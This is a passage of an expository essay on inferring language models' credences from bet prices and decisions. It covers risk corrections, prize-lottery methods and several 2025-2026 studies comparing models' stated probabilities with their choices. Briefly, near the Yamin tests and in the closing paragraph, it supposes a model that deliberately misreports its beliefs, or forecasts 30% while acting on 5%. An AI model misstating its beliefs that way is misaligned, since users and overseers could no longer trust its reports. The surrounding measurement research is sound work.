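Small stakes may not remove the problem for a model. They help with an agent that adds its winnings to its existing wealth, because a penny hardly changes the total. But the prospect-theory formula applies to the winnings alone. With σ at 0.5 and no distortion of the odds, a 0.30 chance of £1 is worth a sure £0.09, since 0.30 × √1 = √0.09, and a 0.30 chance of one penny is worth 0.09 pence. The ticket is undervalued by the same proportion at any stake, so the experimenter needs some other correction.

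### Dividing out a kernel measured with stated odds

Suppose a prompt puts a model in charge of the seaside cinema, and the model has the owner's credences and prices small bets as the owner did, with money worth more in dry weather. The experimenter sees only the prices, and could try to recover the credences like this:

1. Obtain prices for the calls with no odds in the prompt, and take second differences to get the risk-neutral probabilities q.
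2. In fresh contexts, keep the cinema and the payoffs the same, but state that each number of wet days has a probability of 0.2. Obtain prices for the same calls.
3. Take second differences of the new prices and divide each result by 0.2. This gives the kernel.
4. Divide each q from the first step by the kernel for that state, and rescale the results to sum to one if necessary.

With stated odds, this model would price the calls at strikes 0 to 3 at 1.50, 0.80, 0.35 and 0.10. The rest follows by arithmetic:

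| Wet days | Stated odds | q with stated odds | Kernel | q without stated odds | Recovered credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The stated odds have to be about the weather. A draw from five numbered balls would have the same payoffs and odds, but it wouldn't affect the cinema's earnings, so the kernel would be 1 in every state. People can't adopt such odds on request, but a prompt can describe a town where they hold.

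The correction works only if the model values money in the same way whether it reads the odds or judges them for itself. In general,

recovered credence ∝ credence × (kernel with its own odds) / (kernel with stated odds)

and the two kernels cancel only if they are proportional. Suppose the model treats any prompt that contains odds as an exercise in arithmetic, and prices each call at its average payoff. The third step then gives a kernel of 1 everywhere, and the fourth step changes nothing. The experimenter would conclude that the original prices needed no correction.

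Or suppose that the model keeps the cinema's kernel in both cases, but takes 20% off the price of every call when it has to judge the odds itself. Both mistakes survive the correction:

| Wet days | Actual credence | Recovered if the model does arithmetic with stated odds | Recovered if it takes 20% off without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
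| 3 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The discount more than doubles the probability of a completely dry holiday. None of the calls pays out in that case, so low prices for them look like a forecast of dry weather.

Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that the way odds are expressed matters. They replaced the percentages in their lotteries with phrases such as "highly likely" and "somewhat unlikely", chosen to match the probability that each model seemed to attach to the phrase. The curvature of most models stayed about the same, but their loss aversion and probability weighting shifted, even though the odds were supposed to be equivalent. The match was only approximate, because the probabilities of each pair of phrases had to be rescaled to add up to one. The phrases also still give the model some information about the odds, so the experiment doesn't show what happens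 when the model has to rely entirely on its own judgement.

### Estimating risk attitude and belief together

The experimenter can also fit the kernel and the credences together. Andersen and colleagues did this with 25 students, who placed bets with nine bookmakers and made 60 choices between lotteries with stated odds and prizes from −$8 to $8. The lottery choices give information only about risk attitude, whereas the bets also reflect beliefs.

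In the simplest version of the analysis, a payout of y has the utility

U(y) = y^(1−r) / (1 − r)

where r is zero for someone who cares only about average winnings and positive for someone who dislikes risk. For any trial values of r and the credence, this formula gives the expected utility of each option. The difference between two options, divided by a noise parameter, then goes through an S-shaped curve to give the probability of choosing one over the other. A computer searches for the values of r, the credence and the noise that make all the observed choices, lotteries and bets together, as likely as possible.

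A bettor with a credence of 0.75 and an r of 0.57 shows how much the correction can matter. At a bookmaker whose odds imply a probability h, a $1 bet on the event pays 1/h and a $1 bet against it pays 1/(1 − h). Setting the two expected utilities equal gives

credence / (1 − credence) = [h / (1 − h)]^(1−r)

The bettor's odds of 3 to 1 therefore match a bookmaker's odds of about 13 to 1, and the bettor switches sides only when h reaches 0.93. This happens because bets on a likely event pay less but win more often, which appeals to a cautious person even at poor odds. An observer who ignored risk aversion would mistake 0.93 for the bettor's credence.

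Under the formula, errors in r also cause errors in the credence. With a switch at 0.93, an r of 0.4 implies a credence of 0.83 and an r of 0.7 implies 0.68. Andersen and colleagues call the beliefs they recovered "fragile" for a similar reason. Their students were mostly neutral towards risk or fond of it, and fondness for risk makes people look less certain than they are. Correcting for this strikingly changed the estimated beliefs about Donald Rumsfeld's resignation. The gaps between the bookmakers' odds were also too wide to estimate some beliefs precisely. If the odds stopped at 0.9, the cautious bettor would back the event every time, and so would anyone with the same r and a credence from 0.73 to 1.

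A language model can answer many more questions than 25 students, and the experimenter can add bookmakers wherever the odds are too coarse. More data would make the estimate of r more precise, but wouldn't show that the formula for U(y) is right. Andersen and colleagues also fitted a theory in which people distort probabilities, and they say that any inference about beliefs depends on the theory chosen. For a model like Llama 3.1 8B, whose lottery choices fit prospect theory badly, a precise estimate of r might mean very little.

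Joint estimation also assumes that the same r applies to stated odds and to the model's own. It doesn't handle the cinema example either, because U(y) depends only on the payout and not on the weather. Its main advantage over dividing out the kernel is that it carries uncertainty about the risk attitude through to the credence estimate instead of losing it between steps.

### Paying in chances of a prize

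There is a way to avoid measuring the curvature at all. Instead of paying money, each bet can pay in chances of winning one fixed prize. If an agent ends up with a probability P of winning, its expected utility is

P × U(prize) + (1 − P) × U(no prize)

This is linear in P for any U, so an agent that maximises expected utility should care only about its average chance of winning.

For the weather bets, the experimenter could start the model with a 50% chance of the prize and let each call add 10 percentage points to that chance per wet day above the strike. A model with credences of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 should then be willing to give up at most 20, 11, 4 and 1 points for the calls at strikes 0 to 3. Dividing by 10 gives 2.0, 1.1, 0.4 and 0.1, and taking second differences recovers the credences exactly. This method would also recover the right credences from the agent with 10 units of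 money, whose prices for large calls implied a probability of −0.18 for one wet day.

This assumes that ten extra percentage points of probability are worth the same at any starting probability. An agent that distorts probabilities might care more about going from 90% to 100% than from 50% to 60%. The lottery method that Kadane and Winkler studied, for which Andersen and colleagues cite the economist Jacob Marschak, is less affected by such distortion. The agent compares a prize it receives if the event happens with a stated chance of the same prize. The prize's utility therefore cancels, and so does the distortion, as long as it affects the stated probability and the agent's own credence in the same way.

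Wang and colleagues used nearly the same procedure to find out what phrases such as "doubtful" meant to each model. The model chose between a stated chance of a sum of money and a chance of the same sum described by one of the phrases. They took the phrase to mean the stated chance at which the model picked each option half the time. All the models put the phrases in roughly the same order, and the values were broadly similar to people's. Replacing the phrase with "if it rains on three or four days" would make the procedure measure the model's credence in that event.

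Rewarding the model with chances to win a prize would not help in the cinema case, where the prize is worth more in dry weather. This method also assumes that the prize motivates the model, but models in the essay-writing experiments didn't perform better when competing for rewards they preferred.

### Telling the model which costs to use

An experimenter can also give the model a utility function in the prompt, such as by telling it to maximise average winnings, and no correction is needed if the model obeys. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models follow such instructions in medical decisions. The patients might have heart disease, diabetes or a condition causing a child's fever or an infant's crying. For each patient, the model could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate context,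 it stated the probability that the patient had the illness.

Yamin and colleagues then worked out which costs would best explain the decisions. With a probability p of illness, the expected costs are

- (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm, for diagnosing the illness
- p × the cost of a missed illness, for ruling it out
- a fixed cost, for deferring

They assumed that a model usually picks the option with the lowest expected cost, with some randomness, and searched for the costs that made its actual decisions most likely. This method can recover only the ratios between the costs. If a model switches from ruling the illness out to diagnosing it when the probability of illness passes 0.2, it is treating a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1.

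When the prompt specified the costs, the ratios usually moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. They moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and in 25% with minimal effort. DeepSeek R1 was the most likely to move the wrong way, and Llama 4 Scout the most likely to overshoot.

Asking the models for their own costs was no better. This table gives the share of decisions that match the best choice under different costs and probabilities:

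| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its decisions | Costs inferred after adding its own probability to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

The costs had changed, so the last column is less encouraging than it looks. With a probability in the prompt, even one that the model had supplied itself, the models deferred less often and behaved as though deferring had a higher cost. Yamin and colleagues also gave the models the correct probabilities and tried to predict how much their decisions would improve. Predictions that held the costs fixed had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvement. Allowing the costs to change raised the correlation to 0.75. These results cast doubt on the stated-odds correction, which depends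 on putting odds in a prompt without changing the value the model gives to each outcome.

### A circular route to belief

Yamin and colleagues needed a probability for each patient to work out the costs, and they used the one the model stated. They explain that they had to do this because the same decision can follow from different costs if the underlying belief differs. For example, suppose a model starts to diagnose illness at a stated probability of 0.2. It would make the same decisions if its credence in those cases were 0.2 and it treated a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm, or if its credence were 0.5 and it treated the two errors as equally bad.

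Inferring the costs from the model's decisions and its stated probability is reasonable if the aim is to learn the costs, but circular if the aim is to learn what the model believes. Using those costs to recover a credence from the same decisions would return roughly the stated probability, because the costs were derived from it. The agreement would not show whether the model acts on the probability it states.

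Yamin and colleagues checked whether errors in the stated probabilities affected their results. Adding random noise that moved the probabilities by about 10% changed the typical cost ratio by no more than 2.5%, and using the average of five answers changed it by less than 2%. These checks address imprecise reporting, but they can't detect a model that consistently states a probability of 0.2 while acting as if it were 0.5.

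### Fixing both the costs and the correct probability

The circularity disappears if the experimenter knows the correct probability as well as the costs. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Each prompt listed past cases with up to five yes-or-no features, arranged so that the correct probability for a new case followed from the frequencies in the list. The model reported its probability in one prompt and made decisions under nine sets of costs in others.

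They split the extra cost of a bad decision into two parts:

total regret = belief loss + optimisation residual

Belief loss is the extra expected cost of acting on the reported probability instead of the correct one. The residual is the difference in cost between the model's actual action and the optimal action given its reported probability.

Suppose the correct probability of a wet holiday is 0.30, and the deckchair hire business has to keep or cancel an order. Keeping it costs 0.6 if the holiday is wet, and cancelling it costs 0.4 if the holiday is dry, so cancelling is right only if the probability of a wet holiday is above 0.4. A model reports 0.45 but keeps the order. Acting on its report would have meant cancelling, at an expected cost of 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, whereas keeping the order has an expected cost of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The belief loss is therefore 0.10, the residual is −0.10 and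 the total is zero. The model made the right decision despite its report, perhaps because it used a different probability to decide.

On the simplest tasks, with one feature or none, several models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had no regret when they reasoned first. With more features, they began to make mistakes, mainly in their probabilities. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 had large residuals even on the simplest tasks. When given the probabilities, it chose the best action only 87% to 90% of the time without reasoning, but did so reliably with reasoning.

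These results are much better than those from the medical decisions. The tasks were abstract, so the models' habits, such as referring doubtful patients to someone else, were less likely to affect their choices. Results for bets on the weather would probably fall in between. An experimenter who tells a model to maximise its average winnings should therefore let it reason before it chooses, and use gambles with known odds to check that it follows the instruction.

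If a model won't follow the instruction, training may work instead. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to be almost indifferent to risk, aiming for a β of 0.0001, and measured 0.000087 on portfolios it had not seen. But Sun and colleagues rewarded models only for good decisions and found that the decisions improved without a matching improvement in the reported probabilities. They suggest that the models may have learned a shortcut from the evidence to the action. A model trained this way could accept all the right bets on rain without forming a probability of rain that it could report or use elsewhere.

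## Whether accepted bets reveal the same beliefs as stated probabilities

If a model can learn to accept the right bets without forming a probability it could report, there may be no single number to recover. The method works only if the calls at every strike come from the same credences, and the result counts as a belief only if those credences also guide what the model says about the rain and how many deckchairs it orders. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested this by asking models for both probabilities and decisions about the same events. Some found close agreement, and others found frequent contradictions.

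### Sixteen questions about one event

The most thorough test is *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, in which Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder questioned nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. The test used 500 cases of each of three kinds of event: whether a patient in a US health survey had chronic kidney disease, whether a particular player in a game of Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and whether one version of a social science experiment would give a higher average result than another.

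Each case came with sixteen prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, as one of five ranges or as one of five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other thirteen asked for decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these gave no further guidance, and the remaining twelve put four decisions in three different ways:

- act if the probability of the event is at least some threshold
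- act knowing that missing a real case costs r times as much as a false alarm
- accept a bet that gains r points if the event is real and loses 1 point if it isn't

Someone with credence p who wants the most points on average should accept the bet when p × r > 1 − p, or equivalently when p > 1/(r + 1). The error costs lead to the same condition. When r is 4, a model should therefore start to act at a credence of 20% under all three wordings. Smolin and Wilder set r to 2, 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

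They then asked whether a single number for each case could account for all sixteen answers. They call this number z and treat it as a *latent variable*, something nobody observes directly but which affects everything that is observed. The model's stated probability varies randomly around z, with z as its average. For each decision,

odds of acting = [odds of z / odds of t]^k

where the odds of a probability x are x/(1 − x), t is the value of z at which the model acts half the time, and k is positive and sets how sharply its behaviour changes there. With t = 0.20 and k = 4, for example, a model acts about 4% of the time when z is 0.10 and about 90% of the time when z is 0.30. This is an acceptance curve like the one used to find a buying price, except that the belief varies instead of the price.

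Smolin and Wilder fitted these curves on four-fifths of the cases. For the remaining fifth, they estimated z from the three probability reports and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the reports. They measured how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in those models' answers. Predictions for weaker models scored much lower.

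For the strongest models, predictions stayed accurate even for a wording or subject that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the curves. Allowing two latent numbers per case instead of one, or a more flexible curve, didn't improve the predictions. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive power of the answers to all fifteen other questions together, which suggests that bets reveal little beyond what the stated probability does.

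### The right order at the wrong level

Ranking patients correctly is easier than getting a price curve right. A model's bets and stated probabilities could agree on which of two patients is more likely to be ill, even if the model would bet on either only at a probability well above the break-even point.

Weaker models' thresholds often depended on the wording and were higher for bets than for the equivalent decisions. Risk aversion is one possible reason for the higher thresholds. These differences had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, whose thresholds were the closest to the instructed ones among the three models Smolin and Wilder plotted.

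A higher threshold for accepting bets can distort the recovered distribution. Suppose a model has credences of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 in zero to four wet days, and buys a ticket only when the odds of its credence are at least twice the odds implied by the price. Its credence in a wet holiday (three or more wet days) is 0.30, but it will pay at most 0.18 for the ticket. The most it will pay for tickets on "more than 0", "more than 1" and so on would imply an average of 1.6 wet days instead of 2.0. These prices are coherent and all come from the same belief, but the distribution recovered from them is wrong. Asking for selling prices as well could expose the problem, as with any reluctance to accept offers.

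### Bets against a model's own forecast

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found far less agreement in an earlier experiment, reported in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions from the forecasting website Metaculus that opened after the models' training data ended. They first measured each model's confidence, either by asking for it or from the token probabilities of a true-or-false answer. In a separate prompt, they gave the model $100 and the market's probability, told it to maximise either its average money or the average logarithm of its money, and stressed that it should bet in line with its beliefs.

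No model bet in more than 79% of cases on the side its own confidence favoured, and the GPT models often bet on the wrong side more than half the time. When the goal was logarithmic, most models' bets were further from the best bet for their own confidence than a bet of zero would have been.

The models could mostly do the arithmetic. In a warm-up, they bet on a fair coin when the market probability of heads was 0.25. The best bet on heads is then $100 for someone maximising average money and $33 for someone maximising its logarithm. GPT-4o and both Gemini models got this exactly right, and every model except Gemma 2 9B always chose the right side.

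The trouble began when the models had to supply the probability themselves. The market's probability may be part of the reason, because a model saw it only when betting. Suppose a model puts a wet holiday at 0.60 and then learns that the market says 0.80. Moving part of the way towards the market, to 0.70, would make its bet against a wet holiday smaller but wouldn't change its side. It would bet on a wet holiday only if the market's figure made it rethink the question, or if it just backed the favourite. Pal and colleagues did not distinguish between these possibilities, but they found that the models usually chose the same side under both goals, with a correlation of about 0.9, so the bets were far from random.

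An experimenter who offers a ticket at a series of prices runs a similar risk. The model may treat an offer at 0.80 as a hint that rain is likely, even though nobody has told it that the price comes from a market. Its credence would then rise with the price, and the acceptance curve would no longer measure a single credence.

### Answering a question as a bet

A model also makes a kind of bet when it answers a question it might get wrong. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) set explicit stakes: 1 point for a right answer, a loss of λ points for a wrong one and zero for declining to answer. A model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.50 when λ is 1, 0.91 when it is 10 and 0.99 when it is 100.

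Ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, answered three sets of questions, ranging from school mathematics to the difficult Humanity's Last Exam. As the penalty for a wrong answer rose to 100, the models still answered almost every question, and their stated confidence hardly changed. On the hardest set, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average confidence was 0.67, and only 26% of its decisions to answer or decline were consistent with its stated confidence. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

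Wang and colleagues then replaced the model's decision with one made by applying the right threshold to its stated confidence. Every model's score improved. For GPT-5-nano, the average score as a proportion of the penalty rose from −0.69 to nearly zero. The stated confidence therefore contained information that the model had not used. But Gemini 2.5 Flash still lost heavily, because it was often confident in wrong answers.

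Later experiments suggest that models respond more to being offered the option to abstain than to the payoffs attached to it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of small open models. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of abstentions from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstentions, but they fell slightly, by less than one percentage point. In *I-CALM* (2026), raising the penalty for errors from 1 to 100 left GPT-5 mini's error rate on the questions it answered at about 42%, whereas raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 reduced it to 28.5%.

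However, Moon describes an earlier test in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, they still answered too often to beat a policy of never answering.

### Two tests that need no payoffs

Pal et al. and Wang et al. both judged a model's decisions by the payoffs in the prompt. A model that ignores those payoffs fails their tests even if it has a definite belief. For instance, a model might decline to answer whenever its confidence is below 0.10, whatever the penalty. Its decisions would depend entirely on its confidence, but they would lead to heavy losses at a penalty of 100.

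*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes tests that avoid this problem by making no assumption about the model's goals. The tests compare the model's stated probabilities with the decisions it makes in a separate context and with what turned out to be true.

Their first test is whether a decision carries information about the outcome beyond what the stated probability gives. Suppose a model states a 0.30 chance of a wet holiday on 100 occasions, and 30 of those holidays are wet, so its forecasts look well calibrated. Suppose also that it keeps the deckchair order on 60 of those occasions, of which 12 are wet, and cancels it on the other 40, of which 18 are wet. Then 20% of the holidays are wet when it keeps the order and 45% when it cancels, so its decisions carry information about the weather that the stated 0.30 leaves out.

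The second test checks whether decisions shift in one direction as the stated probability rises. With two options, the model should never become less likely to cancel the order as its stated chance of rain rises. With three options, such as diagnosing an illness, ruling it out or deferring, it must be possible to give each option a fixed score so that the average score keeps rising with the stated probability.

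Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both tests exactly when its behaviour matches that of some roughly rational agent who really holds the stated beliefs. "Roughly rational" covers agents who choose with some randomness or prefer a default. The proof doesn't show that the model is such an agent, and a model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could pass if it did so cleverly enough.

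The tests covered DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and two settings of GPT-5, on the same four kinds of medical decision that Yamin and colleagues later used to infer models' costs. All sixteen combinations of model and illness failed the first test, though often by a small margin. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting the illness by an average of about 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, and 15% for Llama. On the second test, nine combinations clearly passed, six were consistent with a flat stretch, and Llama's decisions about fever moved the wrong way.

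Rounding and noise might explain some of the failures on the first test. Models round their stated probabilities, so 0.30 may stand for anything from 0.275 to 0.325, and the decision can recover some of the information lost in rounding. When the probability and the decision come from separate contexts, they also reflect two imperfect readings of the same patient's record, and two readings usually predict better than one. Consistent with this, Smolin and Wilder found little leftover information when they estimated z from all sixteen answers. It averaged less than 5% by their measure for highly capable models.

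### Why the results differ

Most of these studies find at least a loose link between what models say and what they do. Even Pal and colleagues found that models were somewhat more likely to use a search tool when they were less confident in their answer. But the link was very weak in Moon's small models, and Wang and colleagues found that models answered almost everything even when they reported doubts. The other studies differ mostly in how strong a link they find and whether the levels of confidence match as well as their order.

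Model strength explains part of the difference. Smolin and Wilder's results improve steadily with capability, and their best models are newer than any that Pal and colleagues tested. But strength can't explain all of it, because Pal and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models. Across their experiments, a model's consistency had an average correlation of 0.51 with its task performance and only 0.17 with how well calibrated its confidence was.

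The kind of decision also matters. Smolin and Wilder asked about patients and werewolves, where neither answer is a refusal. Wang and colleagues asked models to say nothing in reply to a question, which goes against much of their training to be helpful. Their high penalties also required confidence above 0.91, whereas Smolin and Wilder's thresholds never exceeded a third. None of these studies gave the same models both kinds of decision with matching thresholds, so it is hard to say whether the kind of decision or the threshold matters more.

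Reasoning before answering can also affect how well a model's decisions match its stated probabilities. In every prompt, Smolin and Wilder told the model to reason first. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) compared six small models' answers with and without reasoning, using eight equivalent descriptions of each decision, including bets. Without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of the decisions contradicted the probability the model had given in the same reply. Reasoning reduced this to 5–8% for three of the larger models.

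The stated probabilities changed when the prompt included payoffs, even though the evidence about the event stayed the same. Without reasoning, they moved by 0.16 to 0.24 more than random sampling would explain, and reasoning did not reliably prevent this. For the weather bets, a shift that size would be as large as the whole probability of three wet days. It would distort the recovered probabilities most if it varied with the strike, since each call describes a different payoff.

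### Whose belief the prices measure

A model's stated probability can also vary when the prompt stays the same. Smolin and Wilder gave Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 thirty cases of each kind and had them write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case without naming a probability. The researchers then sampled five estimates of the event's probability from each piece. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

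They also had both models answer all sixteen questions after the same piece of reasoning. Answers given after one piece of reasoning still helped predict answers given after another, so the instances had much in common. But predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when both sets of answers followed the same piece. It therefore makes sense to treat a model's belief as a rough tendency and an instance's belief as more definite.

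This is a serious problem for a price curve if a different instance answers at each strike. Suppose that half the time the model's reasoning dwells on a dry forecast, leading to credences of 0.15, 0.25, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05 in zero to four wet days. The other half of the time it dwells on an approaching storm, and the credences are 0.05, 0.15, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.15. If each instance prices the calls at their average payoff, the prices are:

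| Reasoning | Strike 0 | Strike 1 | Strike 2 | Strike 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry forecast | 1.70 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Approaching storm | 2.30 | 1.35 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

Both instances give exactly two wet days a probability of 0.40. But mixing the rows gives the wrong price for the butterfly, just as mixing kernels did. The butterfly costs −0.20 if the outer calls come from the first row and the middle one from the second, and 1.35 − 0.50 + 0.15 = 1.00 if the rows are swapped. An observer could conclude from these prices that exactly two wet days is impossible or certain.

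Averaging the prices at each strike would solve this, as it did for kernels. Here the averages are the original bookmaker's prices, which give a sensible distribution, but it is not the distribution of either instance.

If a model reasons in many different ways across contexts, its acceptance threshold would be close to the median of the prices its reasoning gives, not their average. Unlike averages, these medians need not fit any single probability distribution. With only two lines of reasoning, there may be no single threshold. For example, if the model is offered the call at strike 1 for 0.90, 1.00 or 1.30 in fresh contexts, it buys after reasoning about the storm and declines after reasoning about the dry forecast, so it accepts half the time at each price. The acceptance curve is flat between the prices that the two lines of reasoning give, so it doesn't cross one half at a single point.

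The experimenter can avoid this by reusing the same reasoning for every offer. Instead of using 100 fresh contexts for each offer, the experimenter could have the model write ten pieces of reasoning about the weather, then draw ten answers from each at every price and strike. This takes the same 5,600 answers as before but gives a separate price curve for each piece of reasoning. The experimenter can then average the resulting distributions and see how much they differ.

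The shared reasoning could settle the answers before the bets begin. If it mentions a 30% chance of a wet holiday, the bets may simply follow from that figure. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied one model, gpt-oss-20b, as it moved around a small maze. When they replaced its reasoning with text from a different decision and forced it to choose, its choice followed the transplanted text. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning. Smolin and Wilder were therefore wise to keep numbers out of the instructions for the shared reasoning.

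A third option is to ask for every price in one question. One instance then gives the whole curve, but, as with the forecasts of stock returns, the prices may agree only because the model made them fit each other. Shared reasoning with separate offers seems better for testing the method, because the model can't see the other prices when it answers each offer and so can't fit its answer to them.

### From yes-or-no events to a whole distribution

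These betting and decision experiments all use events that either happen or don't, so none of them recovers a distribution over more than two outcomes. A belief about whether a patient has kidney disease takes one probability to describe, but a belief about the number of wet days, which has five possible values, takes four. Smolin and Wilder gained nothing from a second latent number, but that does not show that a model's bets on the number of wet days would be consistent with a single distribution.

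*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) comes closest to testing this, though it involves no bets. Models played a variant of chess in which each player secretly chooses which piece the opponent must capture to win. On every turn, they chose a move and gave the probability that each of several opposing pieces was the secret one. On 62 occasions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured a piece it had given a probability above 0.5, and it was right once. This mainly shows poor calibration. Two model configurations also did better when asked about isolated positions than during a game, by 28 and 41 percentage points, so a belief measured outside a task may be a poor guide to the belief a model uses during the task.

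An experimenter could extend Smolin and Wilder's method to the weather with forecasts for several hundred holidays. For each one, the model would state its probabilities, accept or decline tickets and calls at each strike, and decide on orders for the deckchair hire. The latent variable would be a distribution over the five outcomes. If the model really had such a distribution, the one inferred from its tickets and orders should predict its call prices accurately enough to give the correct butterfly prices. This is a much harder test than ranking patients, because a small error in a call price becomes a large one in the butterfly price.

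### Whether a predictable number is a belief

Some philosophers would say that passing that test is enough for a model to have beliefs about the weather, whether or not anything inside it looks like a probability. On this *interpretationist* view, which Smolin and Wilder take from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them.

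Interpretationism suits a method based on betting, but it inherits the method's main difficulty, which is that many combinations of credence and value predict the same bets. To choose between them, an interpretationist has to look at other behaviour. Smolin and Wilder use the model's stated probabilities. They assume that these average out at z, the model's latent belief, so the scale of z comes from the model's reports and not from its bets. If a model always reported 0.20 but acted on 0.30, z would be 0.20 and its decision thresholds would look too low. The strongest model's thresholds were close to the instructed ones under all three wordings, so there is good evidence that its reports and its choices use nearly the same scale.

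A sceptic can accept all of this and still say that the number is only a convenient summary. A printed table of kidney disease risks, with instructions for using it, would also give answers that one number could predict, and nobody thinks the table has beliefs. An interpretationist can reply that the table works for only one kind of question, whereas the strongest models' answers stayed predictable in unfamiliar wordings and subjects. It takes judgement to decide how much variety is enough to show belief, and yes-or-no questions cover only a small part of what people do with their beliefs. Smolin and Wilder don't try to settle the dispute. Pal and colleagues think it plausible that models have no fixed inner confidence.

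In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question, state their confidence, and later decide whether to show the answer to a user. Their stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. In Gemma 4, changing an internal pattern of activity linked to stated confidence also changed the later decision. This is evidence that reports and choices share a cause, which is necessary for inferring a model's stated probabilities from its bets. But that cause seems closer to a readiness to stand by an answer than to an estimate of its truth. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that stated confidence and token probabilities each helped predict when four models would abstain, even after controlling for the other, so more than one internal signal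 may be involved.

Whether the implied probability is a belief or only a summary of the model's choices hardly matters for predicting the deckchair orders, because the number is useful either way. It matters more if the model's forecast to the town is a 30% chance of a wet holiday while its orders and bets all fit a probability of 5%. If the 5% is a belief, the model has misreported it and may have lied. If the 5% only summarizes the model's choices, then the forecast and the choices disagree, and there is no more reason to treat one as the model's belief than the other.
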